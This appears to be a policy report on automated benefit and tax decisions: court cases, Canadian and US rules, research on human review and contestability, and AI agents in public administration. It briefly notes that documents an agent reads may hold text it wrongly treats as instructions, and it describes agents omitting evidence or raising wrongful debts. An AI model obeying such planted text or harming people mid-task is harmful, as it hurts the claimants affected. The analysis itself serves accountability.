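South Africa's regulations for the Social Relief of Distress grant in many cases treated the result of an automated check as final. The government launched the grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant, and it now pays 370 rand a month, about $23. From April 2022, people could apply only online. The social security agency checked each applicant against government databases and bank accounts.

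One test was whether money had arrived in the applicant's account. A deposit could be a loan, or money she was holding for a relative, but the system counted it as income. The result was definitive, so she could not rebut it with evidence of a loan, as she could have rebutted a presumption. People who wanted to appeal also had to do so online.

About 16 million people received the grant at the start and 5.6 million in 2022, out of an estimated 18.3 million in the target group. The drop is large, but it does not measure wrongful refusals, because the checks will also have found people who really had an income.

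The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued in 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorized the automated bank and database checks. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes the online-only process as having affected the rights to equality and social security. Gaffley reads the judgment as allowing automation, provided that officials monitor whether the system meets constitutional requirements.

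The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026. If the court upholds the ruling, the agency could presumably still use bank data to select applications for closer review, but it would need another way to establish that a deposit was income.

### Missing return journeys in Britain

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), made a comparable inference from travel records. In 2025 it suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families that it believed had moved abroad. It had matched claims against Home Office data, which showed a parent leaving the country but not returning. The records were incomplete. Some families in Northern Ireland, for instance, had flown home through Dublin and crossed a land border where nobody checks passports.

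HMRC stopped the money and asked the parents for documents, such as bank statements and letters from a school or doctor, to prove they still lived in the United Kingdom. It apologized after the Guardian and The Detail, a Northern Irish news site, reported the errors that October, and later accepted that thousands of the families had never left.

When most people are honest, even a small share of missing records can make most of the flags wrong. As an invented example, suppose a million families that claim the benefit travel abroad and return in a year, the data misses 1 percent of their returns, and another 5,000 families emigrate without telling HMRC. The match would flag 15,000 families, and 10,000 of them would be at home.

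HMRC could have tested its suspicion without writing to anyone, because its payroll tax records show which parents an employer in Britain is paying. It had checked those records during a pilot, dropped the check when it expanded the scheme, and brought it back after the errors came to light. The check could not have cleared parents who had no job, but it would have spared many working parents a month or more without the benefit.

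### Two rulebooks for officials

Canada and the United States have tried to control automation by instructing their own agencies, without new legislation. Canada's Treasury Board issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019 and has since revised it. The directive sorts systems into four impact levels. The US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that had required agencies to notify people harmed by certain AI-assisted decisions.

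| | Canada's directive | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, including rule-based ones | AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects |
| Notice | Agencies say beforehand that they use automation, and afterwards explain the decision | No separate duty to tell the person |
| Appeal | Agencies tell people about the ways to challenge a decision that already exist | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
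| Human role | An official makes the final decision at the two highest levels | Oversight suited to the use |
| Enforcement | Treasury Board, through internal compliance measures | Agencies must stop uses that do not comply, but can grant themselves waivers |

Canada's rules are stronger on notice and cover more of the systems that have caused trouble. A rule-based program like Michigan's MiDAS would fall under Canada's directive, but probably outside M-25-21 because it was not AI. The American memorandum is stronger on appeal, at least on paper, since Canadian agencies only have to point people to existing remedies.

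M-25-21 gave agencies a year to bring high-impact systems up to its minimum practices, which include testing before launch and continued monitoring, and required them to stop using systems that fell short. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a practice by deciding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report waivers to the budget office.

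Both rulebooks are instructions from one part of the executive to another, a weakness Chaney wants to avoid by legislating. A later government can withdraw them without asking the legislature, as happened to the American memorandum's predecessor. Someone whose benefit has stopped would normally need another legal ground, such as a statute or a constitutional right, to take the agency to court.

### Proof about the system and proof about the person

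Several of these rules do require agencies to prove something. Canadian agencies must test a system and validate the data it uses, and American agencies must test high-impact AI. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025), which drafts federal bills, advises that a law allowing automated decisions will usually require whoever arranges the system to take reasonable steps to ensure that a human official could validly have made the same decisions. Chaney's proposals for risk assessment and published tests would impose similar duties, and an agency that took such duties seriously would have found it hard to launch Robodebt.

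But such duties concern the system as a whole. If a program is right about 98 percent of 100,000 people, an agency may reasonably conclude that it works well, but the program will still be wrong about 2,000. When one of those 2,000 people contests the decision and the evidence is inconclusive, the test result does not determine whether she or the agency should lose. It may even count against her, because an official who knows the program is usually right has less reason to believe her.

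On that narrower question, the South African ruling helps the individual most. If it survives the appeal, the agency can no longer rely on a regulation to treat a bank deposit as proof of income. Chaney's bill would give people notice, a human check and a full review, which would help them present a case, but her published list of requirements doesn't assign the burden of proof. M-25-21 offers review, and Canada's directive mainly adds notice and reasons. The new NDIS debt procedure adds notice, reasons and time to reply, but the participant must still show how she spent the money.

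In the same package of August amendments, the Australian Parliament reversed the burden of proof in certain proceedings over the mistreatment of people who report wrongdoing in the NDIS, but not for participants accused of owing a debt.

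## What research found about explanations, human review and access to evidence

Many of the safeguards in these newer rules resemble ones that the American law professor Danielle Citron proposed in *Technological Due Process* in 2008, before Robodebt or MiDAS existed. She had studied states' benefit software and found that programmers often changed the rules while turning them into code. Colorado's system imposed income and asset limits on breast cancer patients that Medicaid law did not allow, and its questions for people seeking food stamps included whether they were beggars. It kept no record of the rules it applied in each case, so someone who lost a benefit could not trace the reason.

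Citron wanted every system to produce an audit trail showing the facts and the rule behind each small step of a decision, as well as who had entered the facts. Agencies would train hearing officers to expect mistakes from computers, and officers would have to explain in detail how far they had relied on a computer. Independent experts would write test cases with known answers, and the agency would run them before launch and after every policy change.

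She also thought that courts applying the *Mathews* test would undervalue expert evidence about software. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to examine a program and has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault that wrongly costs 4,000 people $500 each. The expected benefit to one claimant is 0.1 × $500, or $50, so a judge who considers only that claimant's case will not require the examination. The expected benefit to everyone affected is 0.1 × 4,000 × $500, or $200,000, which is four times the expert's fee.

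In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extended the argument to scoring systems. They wanted regulators to test these systems and individuals to be able to challenge them. Both proposals assume that an official who knows computers make mistakes will catch those mistakes, and that a person who learns the reasons for a decision can do something about it. Some psychological research supported Citron, since people trained about overreliance on computers checked the computers' output more carefully. Researchers have since tested both assumptions more directly.

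### Whether officials correct a wrong output

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. The experts could revise the score, and the researchers measured how far the revised score was from an objective rating.

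When a score was too harsh, experts left it 22 percent further from the right mark if it was labelled as coming from an AI. For example, if they left a harsh human score 10 points from the right mark on average, they would leave the same score 12.2 points away when they thought it came from an AI. The label made no clear difference to lenient scores. This is a problem for people facing adverse decisions, because they need officials to correct harsh errors. But the effect is moderate, and the experts did not fully correct the scores they attributed to people either.

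Officials can also give too little weight to a good tool. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen on predictions about defendants awaiting trial. People who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. In another experiment, participants who saw such advice changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases.

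Whether human review works therefore depends less on how often people override a computer than on which outputs they override. Participants in a study listed in *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* rejected advice that the evidence contradicted, but they selectively followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. Reviewers who behave this way would be least useful for catching the most harmful errors of a system like the Dutch risk model, which are those that match such stereotypes.

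The best evidence for combining people with algorithms is a randomized trial in child protection, with a sample of 4,681. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave workers an algorithm's predictions as they decided which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the predictions, and Grimon and Mills calculated that people and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

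That impressive result is an average over all the children, so it does not show how often workers corrected the algorithm when it had wrongly scored a family as dangerous. The benefit also may not carry over to other offices. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would be out of work, hoping the caseworkers would spend more effort on people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their behavior, but not as intended.

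Plans for new systems still tend to assume that reviewers are competent. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on food stamp payments, assumes that human reviewers will correct 80 percent of the real errors that reach them. If they correct only half, the savings will be smaller, so an agency should measure the rate in its own office before relying on the projection.

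### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who now teaches at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies cause harm by making faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable. A government can answer almost any criticism of a system by pointing to the official who has the final say. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes his observation that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

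The welfare tool Avola shows how officials who formally have the final say can have less discretion in practice. A public register of algorithms describes Avola as support for caseworkers, who make the decisions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports the doubts of someone from a civil society organization, who pointed out that the register cannot show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and they may have to justify any departure from the recommendation in writing, for quality-assurance staff to check.

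If caseworkers can agree with the tool without giving reasons, its recommendation works as a presumption that they have to rebut. Citron's rule would instead require reasons from officers who relied on the computer. Recording overrides, as with Australia's aged care tool, is useful, but an agency that wants real review should require about as much effort to agree as to disagree, at least when the decision takes something from the person.

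One reply to Green is that oversight fails because agencies organize it badly, and that they could fix this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out conditions for doing so. Reviewers must know that they may override the system, and their training must include cases in which it is wrong. The extra time an override takes must not hurt their careers. When they decide, they also need to see the system's confidence level, what drove its output and where its limits are.

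An agency could check whether it meets these conditions with the method Goulas and colleagues used. It could slip 100 cases with known errors into the reviewers' normal work and count how many they correct, while stopping any wrong letters before they go out. A low count would show that a reviewer's signature gives little assurance that a decision is correct.

Results like Grimon and Mills's show that human judgment can add something, so it would be wrong to conclude that officials are useless. But they don't prove Green too pessimistic, because his own remedy would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public approves the system. A randomized trial provides that kind of evidence, but very few of the systems that wrongly took people's money had anything comparable.

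Surveys only partly support his worry about false reassurance. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports one study in which explanations and a way to appeal made a decision process seem fairer to people, but which found no such effect for human oversight. A later study did find that human oversight made the process seem fairer. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that many British participants preferred human caseworkers to an AI that was just as fast and accurate, and that mentioning an appeal process did little to change this. All of these results concern how fair a process seems, and a process can seem fairer without correcting any more errors.

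### Approved with $200 more a month

Suppose a city lends tenants money for rental deposits. Its software gives one point for every $100 of monthly income, takes away one point for every $1,000 of debt, and requires 20 points. A tenant earns $2,300 a month and has $5,000 of debt on file, so she scores 23 − 5 = 18. The city writes that it would have approved her if her income had been $200 a month higher.

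Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, and the CJEU has suggested that something like it may satisfy the GDPR. Its advantages are that the tenant does not need to understand the formula and the city does not have to publish it. The tenant can also take an extra shift and reapply with a good chance of success, an option researchers call recourse.

Now suppose the debt belongs to a stranger with the same name. Her correct score is 23, and the city should have given her the loan. The letter would be identical, because it describes how the formula treats the data on file, whether or not the data are right. She might work extra hours for months to offset somebody else's debt. A letter saying she would have qualified with $2,000 less debt would have alerted her at once, but the city chose which fact to vary.

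Huang and Grote (2026) conclude in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They define contestability strictly, as having enough information to demand that the decision be revoked. They also point out that developers and agencies must show that a model is reliable overall, while the individual has to find the error in her own case.

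An explanation that seems to expose a wrong decision may prove little. Suppose the tenant learns that somebody with almost identical finances got the loan. If the two should receive the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the other person's approval. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove this formally in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. The conflict shows that the model makes an error in her case or a similar one, which is true of most models. Sometimes neither decision is wrong. For example, a lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an 18-year-old who is otherwise the same.

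Other explanations have the same weakness. A popular method called LIME estimates which facts pushed a score up or down in cases similar to the person's own. If it shows that asking for a larger loan improved an applicant's chances, the model is probably flawed, but the applicant could still be a bad risk.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify better grounds for overturning a decision. The person affected can show that the data were wrong and that the correct data would have changed the result. They can also produce relevant evidence that the software did not use. A student accused of cheating, for example, might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. On either ground, the person is holding the decision-maker to its own standards and does not have to persuade it that its policy is unfair. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law already entitles people to some of this evidence.

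### Equally accurate models that disagree

Their remaining ground applies even when the data are correct. A team that trains a model makes many choices that nobody can fully justify, including the random number that starts the process. Different choices produce models that are about equally accurate but disagree about some people, which is called predictive multiplicity. For example, if two models are each wrong about 10 people in 100, and these are different people, the models disagree about 20.

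Suppose the city trains 100 models in the same way, all about equally accurate, and 70 of them would refuse the tenant while 30 would approve her. If the data justify a refusal, 30 models are wrong about her. If they justify an approval, 70 are. At least 30 percent are therefore wrong either way. For models drawn at random from the same training process,

probability of an error about her ≥ min(share approving, share refusing) = min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3

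The bound assumes that her data are accurate and that the city has no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others. It measures how dependable the training process is for someone like her. It does not mean that her refusal has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, because the calculation cannot show which group of models is right.

This disagreement matters most for the burden of proof. If the city has to show that the tenant is a bad risk, a 70 to 30 split among its equally good models gives it a weak case, and a split near 50 to 50 gives it almost none. If the tenant has to show that she is a good risk, the same split leaves her without proof too. Freiesleben and colleagues want decision-makers to tell people how much the models disagreed about them. An agency could also send every case above a certain level of disagreement to an official before refusing anyone.

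This ground would not have helped people challenge MiDAS or Robodebt, because both systems followed fixed rules. It could apply to systems trained on past cases, like the Dutch risk model, but only if someone trains the alternative models, which an individual benefit recipient cannot do.

### What happened in 168 cases

A person who wants to prove any of this needs the agency's data, its records or access to the system. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined how much difference such access made in 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. The disputes came from 19 countries and covered employment, credit, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. The study counted a claim as successful if it led to a judgment for the claimant, a court order, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

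| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, 101 of the 109 with some access to evidence succeeded (93 percent), compared with 1 of the 11 without access (9 percent). The one success without access concerned California's unemployment agency, which reversed mass lockouts after a public outcry. All six failures with full access were claims against online platforms, which a US law, Section 230, protects from liability for what users post.

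Explanations seemed to make no difference. Claimants with access to the evidence succeeded at least 92 percent of the time, whether they had received a detailed explanation, a partial one or none. The four claimants who had a detailed explanation but no access all lost.

These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Stewart coded every case alone. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, his coding of access matched the first round 94 percent of the time, which shows he was consistent but would not catch a mistake he made both times. The totals also do not fully match. The main results have 120 resolved cases, with 8 failures among those with access and 10 among those without, while the comparison of explanations has 121, with 7 and 12. The gap between the groups is too large for this discrepancy to matter much, but it casts some doubt on the details.

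Selection is a bigger problem, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong, and companies often settle once damaging documents are about to come out. The coding of borderline cases adds to the problem. Stewart recorded partial access if claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. People with strong cases are more likely to make specific claims, so the coding itself links access to success.

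Some cases also have little to do with evidence. At least three of the failures without access were claims against Uber and Lyft that were subject to arbitration clauses, which data about the algorithm would not have removed. The successes include Amazon's decision to drop a hiring tool after an internal audit. Stewart calls the survey diagnostic and not causal, so it does not show that giving everyone access would raise their chances from 9 to 93 percent.

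It still shows what people did with the evidence they got. They checked whether the data were right, compared their treatment with other people's, or tested how the system responded to changes. Comparison often requires data that no individual has. A rejected applicant to the tutoring company iTutorGroup would have seen only her own rejection. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law obtained $365,000 from the company because the combined results for many applicants showed that its software filtered out people over 55.

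### A right to test the system

Stewart's main proposal is a right to test a system with altered inputs, which he calls counterfactual interrogation. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her own case and see the score, its margin of uncertainty and her ranking. The organization would not have to reveal how the model works.

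In his example, hiring software rejects Maria, who is 58, with a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. This suspicious result gives her grounds for an appeal and shifts the burden of proof to the employer. If the employer cannot justify the difference, she wins. Huang and Grote independently suggest letting people make a limited number of their own queries.

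The tenant in the deposit example could set the debt to zero and see her score rise to 23. She would still have to prove the debt was not hers, but she would know it was worth proving. Someone like Eric Loomis could see how much each answer contributed to his risk score. This improves on an explanation because the person chooses which inputs to change.

The proposal fits benefit agencies less well than employers. Stewart's test for an appeal looks mainly for results that change when they should not, but Robodebt's results stayed the same when they should have changed. Moving all of a person's wages into the months before she claimed a benefit would not have changed her debt, because the software used only the annual total. A good testing right should therefore cover both faults.

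Stewart would restrict direct testing of fraud-detection systems, since fraudsters could use it to learn how to avoid detection. Licensed representatives would test those systems on people's behalf. This is sensible, but many of the worst decisions against benefit recipients were accusations of fraud. Stewart also surveyed government benefits but left them out of his list of how much access each field should get. Because an organization might cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, he wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

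Testing is possible only if the agency still has the version that made the decision. After a workshop in January 2024, Landau and colleagues recommended requiring a system to give the same output for the same inputs when a decision is challenged, which means keeping old versions and thorough records. They also recommended an "off-ramp", so that an agency can stop using a system that proves too hard to challenge, however much it has already spent.

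### When the records are missing

If the organization has not kept the version of the AI system that made the decision, Stewart would presume in favor of the person affected. He borrows this from the legal rule of adverse inference. When a party loses or destroys evidence it should have preserved, a court may infer that the evidence would have hurt that party.

The case for this rule is strong when an agency controls the records. Without it, an agency with a bad system would be better off deleting its logs, which the individual could never have kept herself. Stewart would require organizations to keep logs for three years, compared with six months under the AI Act. Even three years might be too short for debts like the Dutch ones, unless the period began when the agency demanded the money.

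The drawback is that some people who do owe money will avoid paying because a file was lost. An agency can limit this if it is allowed to rebut the inference with other evidence, such as an employer's payroll records. It should also have to search properly, which the Dutch redress agency failed to do, before anyone draws a conclusion from an empty file.

### Few people appeal

Stewart's 50 queries would suit a determined person with time and a computer, but he accepts that most people may need professional help. He proposes standard tests that run automatically on request, plain-language reports and publicly funded testing services. In her interviews about software that detects illegal holiday rentals, Yurrita Semperena found that contesting a decision is usually cooperative. People make sense of the decision with officials and others, and they need social support to go through with a challenge.

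The available figures suggest that most people would not challenge a decision at all. In the United States, consumers dispute about 8 million credit-report entries a year, according to Stewart, equal to about 4 percent of the 200 million people who use credit. He uses this figure to reassure organizations that they could afford testing, but the low rate is a concern where correcting errors depends on individual challenges. The share of government decisions that people challenge can be similarly small.

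| Decision | Share challenged | Share of challenges that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parking tickets in Chicago | 7% | No figure |
| Fraud findings in Michigan | About 7% | 41%, counting all appeals against the agency |
| Robodebt debts based on averaging | About 0.1% reached a first-tier ruling on averaging | About 79%, on that point |

The rows measure slightly different things, and there seem to be no official statistics that track automated decisions from the first notice to the final appeal. But Michigan later reversed about 70 percent of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, so the lack of an appeal was not evidence that a finding was correct.

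Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor how many people challenge a system, since a high rate may indicate a flaw. This is useful, but it would have missed the flaws in Robodebt, which few people challenged. The share of challenges that succeed is a better warning sign. When four out of five tribunal rulings on the same point go against an agency, it should stop and check the rest of its decisions, even if only a few hundred people have complained.

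When few people appeal, better evidence can correct only a small share of wrong decisions. As a rough illustration, suppose a system makes 10,000 wrong decisions and 7 percent of the people affected challenge them. If 9 percent of those 700 challenges succeed, the agency corrects 63 decisions. If better evidence raised the success rate to 93 percent, it would correct 651. That would matter a great deal to the 588 additional people, but more than 9,300 wrong decisions would still stand.

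Citron's version of the *Mathews* test depends on the same point, because an expert who finds a fault in one claimant's case is worth $50,000 only if the agency then corrects the other 3,999 cases. Michigan eventually reviewed its old findings, but Australia's department kept using averaging on everyone else.

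## 2025 and 2026: AI agents enter public administration, and what record their decisions leave

Programs like MiDAS and Robodebt apply the same fixed rules to everyone, so a fault that an expert finds in one usually affects every case. AI agents are built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, and pursue a goal over several steps using tools such as databases and email. An agent may handle two similar cases differently, so someone challenging its decision needs to find out what it did in her own case. Whether she can depends on what the agency stored.

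### Rules engines, risk scores and agents

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides government AI systems into five types. It puts two systems in different types only where the technical difference between them affects a public value, such as accountability or a person's ability to contest a decision.

| Type | Where its rules come from | Can experts inspect them? | Example |
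|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Programmers write them | Yes, though there may be thousands | Texas's benefits system, TIERS |
| Glass-box | It learns them from data | Yes | A child-welfare risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |
| Black-box | It learns them from data | Not meaningfully | Amazon's abandoned tool for screening job applicants |
| General-purpose | It learns from broad data, usually at an outside company | No | New York City's MyCity chatbot |
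| Agentic | Usually a general-purpose model with tools | No | Estonia's planned upgrade of its Bürokratt assistant |

MiDAS and Robodebt were rules engines, the first type. Risk scores like the Dutch tax office's belong to the second or third.

Suppose tax records show that a woman on benefits earned $1,200 in March that she did not declare. A rules engine compares her declared and recorded income and sends a debt letter if they differ by more than a set amount. A risk model scores her case, and an official decides whether to investigate. An AI agent might be asked to find out whether the agency overpaid her. It could look up her employer, request the March payslips, read the reply, recalculate her benefit and draft a letter, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one.

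This flexibility could help people. An agent that first contacted Deanna Amato's old employer could have cleared her of almost the whole debt before she heard of it. But an agent given the same instructions as her case officer would have raised the same debt faster.

Rystrøm and colleagues argue that agencies must oversee an agent while it works, because checking its final output is no longer enough. They also found that researchers often conflate different kinds of AI system. Of 91 widely cited papers on AI in government, 31 percent used one kind of system to motivate the work but studied another, and 41 percent drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. Most of the experiments on human review concerned scores and recommendations, so their results may not carry over to agents.

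Governments use the word "agentic" loosely too. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, generally reserves it for several coordinated agents that work over long periods with little supervision, according to its working group's post *Governing with agentic AI* (2026). But Germany's agentic AI program included tools that only transcribe meetings.

### What governments had deployed by December 2026

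Some agents work for the applicant. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) describes assistants that take a request in plain words, decide which steps it requires and carry them out, with human support when needed. Estonia plans for Bürokratt to query government databases for citizens and eventually to coordinate agents from different agencies.

People also use ordinary chatbots for this. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites an estimate that about 1 percent of requests to Google's Gemini seek help in dealing with government. The paper also collects 84 potential cases, in 11 jurisdictions, of AI causing a surge in demand for a public service. Caseloads at some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, rose by 55 percent in 2025, and the courts largely blamed AI-generated claims.

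The evidence that AI caused these surges is uneven, because only some of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues plotted began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The additional claims may also have merit. Few people contest even wrong decisions, so a large rise in challenges could mean that more people are getting errors corrected. Charging a fee is the quickest way for a government to reduce demand, but it would again deter some people from contesting wrong decisions.

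A second group of agents prepares cases for officials. Germany's digital ministry, the BMDS, tested nine products in 20 pilots across 19 municipalities between March and May 2026. The ministry's *Deutschland kann KI* reports that one product, Myo, cut the processing time for applications for help with care costs by 45 percent. Another, LeistungsLotse, worked on housing benefit applications, which two people still had to check. Munich tested automatic summaries of the long immigration files behind citizenship applications. The AI did not decide a case on its own or issue an automated notice in any of the pilots.

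One of the German pilots could help people obtain evidence. The Neckar-Odenwald district used an agent to answer requests for personal data under the GDPR, and answers that used to take two to four weeks took between a few hours and a day. These figures don't measure whether the answers included all the relevant documents.

Germany is also developing SPARK, a set of agentic tools for planning and permit procedures. The tools check whether an application is complete and plausible and prepare a proposed decision, according to *SPARK* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. Staff make the final decision, which may be a refusal.

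The closest American example comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose machine-learning models already flag unusual tax returns. The agency compares these returns with other data for signs of fraud or identity theft. Bracken (2026), in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, reports that the IRS is now piloting an agent for the next stage. Jim Clifford, the official responsible, wants the agent to read the taxpayer's response, "summarize it, build a case, and hand it off to an employee." He gave no deployment date and said a human would always make the judgments.

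The employee may still depend heavily on the agent. An employee who doubts a risk score can open the file and form her own view, but an agent that builds the case also selects what she reads first. If a taxpayer sends 40 pages and the agent's summary omits a police report on page 31, she may decide against him without knowing the report exists. She could read all 40 pages, but then the agent would save her little time.

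Staff cuts make that reading less likely. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because agencies no longer have the resources. Rojas was talking about AI and IT work in general, not benefit decisions, and he wanted agents to have minimal privileges. But a benefits office with too few staff faces the same pressure.

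The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in announcing agents that decide or act for the state. In April 2026 its government set a target to move half of its sectors and services to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*). The government launched its first four agents in May, including one for tax audits, and will assess ministers on how quickly they adopt the technology (Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first cohort of AI agents for government services*). In November the cabinet met to set out its plans for AI across government services and unveiled a platform called FedAI (The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026).

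The published description of the tax agent is much more modest than the April target. The agent is supposed to improve data verification and the review of tax cases, and the description does not indicate that it can assess a penalty. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* reports that in August officials adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables" for the program's strategic work, in areas such as policy and government performance. That principle may not apply to decisions about individuals.

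Kansas's labor department, which pays unemployment benefits, has automated some adjudication so that staff can concentrate on cases that need judgment, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). Kansas is a borderline case because the software may be an ordinary rules engine and may only approve claims.

None of these governments has documented an adverse decision that an AI agent made on its own, and there seems to be no confirmed case elsewhere. This is weak evidence that no agent has made one, because agencies disclose little about automation, as the review of Australian agencies' websites found. Britain's ICO expects agents to increase automated decision-making and warns that their complexity could make it harder for people to exercise their rights.

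### What a decision record must contain

A decision record is the stored material that lets others reconstruct how a decision was made. Citron designed her audit trail for rules engines. An agent also chooses which facts to look for and writes notes that it later relies on, so its record needs to include those choices and notes.

Suppose the woman with $1,200 in undeclared wages replies that the money was holiday pay from a job that ended in January, and attaches a payslip. An AI agent investigates and drafts a letter demanding $600.

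| Step | What the agency should store | An error this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The full text, the exact model and settings, and what the agent may do | The agency told the agent to treat an unclear payslip as proof of current work |
| Documents retrieved | Each document as it stood that day, the search terms, and results the agent did not open | The agent used last year's income limit |
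| Tool calls | Every request, the reply, the time and any failure | The agent looked up someone with the same name |
| Intermediate summaries | Every version, with links to the passages behind it | The summary left out that the job had ended |
| Action | The letter or change to her account, who approved it and what that person saw | The official approved the debt without opening her reply |

An AI agent's instructions can determine the outcome before the agent reads the case file. They may come from the public agency, the supplier and the company that made the model, so the record has to combine all of them. A document can also contain text that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction, which is another reason to keep exact copies of the documents.

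The law can change between the decision and the appeal. According to openCode's *SPARK API*, SPARK draws on a structured, versioned collection of legal rules that its developers update continuously. Without the version used for the decision, a tribunal could not tell whether the agent had misread a rule or correctly applied one that later changed.

Failed tool calls are easy to overlook. If the payroll database is down when the agent searches it, the lack of a result is not evidence about the woman's job. If the record included only successful searches, it would look as if the agent had checked and found no evidence for her account.

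The last step in the record must cover what the official did as well as what the agent did. A named, timestamped approval shows only that someone clicked a button. Recording which pages the official opened and what she changed would give some indication of whether she reviewed the case, though it could not prove that she thought about it.

Storing the text would cost little. One product in the German pilots processed 1.3 million tokens (words or parts of words) per application. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 5 megabytes, so a million such records would take up about 5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Scanned documents need more space, and a detailed file on a million people requires good security, but saving money would still be a weak reason for an agency to delete the text.

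Software can record an agent's work more completely than a human official can record her own. It can save each search, document and draft as the agent works. An official can write down her reasons, but she cannot list every page she skimmed or every thought that influenced her. The BMDS requires that SPARK let staff inspect all of the AI's working steps at any time. A record like this would probably have settled whether an employee or MiDAS decided Hyon Pak's case.

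SPARK's developers overstate its transparency when they promise that it has "no black-box character". A user may be able to trace every document and draft, but nobody can fully inspect how the language model turned the documents into the drafts. The record also helps the person affected only if she can get it, and defendants in the Post Office prosecutions could not get Fujitsu's logs themselves.

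### Repeated runs can differ

A tribunal that checks an agent's decision by giving it the same file again may get a different result, whereas Robodebt would have produced the same debt every time. A language model usually generates its words partly at random, and a different word early on can lead to a different search or conclusion.

Turning off this randomness does not always solve the problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, at a setting that should have given identical answers, and got 80 different ones. The computer processed each question in a batch with other requests, and the batch size slightly changed how it rounded numbers. After they rewrote part of the software, all 1,000 answers matched.

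Many such differences are harmless. The answers first diverged over Feynman's birthplace. Of these, 992 gave Queens, New York, and eight gave New York City, which are both correct. But a difference of a few words could matter when an agent decides whether a letter counts as a reasonable explanation. An agency that runs its own model could adopt the same fix, while one that rents a model depends on the provider to do so. In either case, the agent may find different documents if the databases have changed since.

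An agency could also abuse this variation. Suppose the agent wrongly recommends recovering money from a certain woman in 30 percent of runs. If officials run it up to three times and keep the first adverse result, the chance that she gets a wrong demand is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

The record should therefore include every run, not only the one that led to the letter. Variation between runs also makes it harder to test the agent with altered inputs, because a changed result may be due to chance. If the agency runs the unaltered file 20 times and the agent recommends recovery in 11 of them, that near-even split is itself a reason to doubt the decision.

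### An error in one summary can pass into later steps

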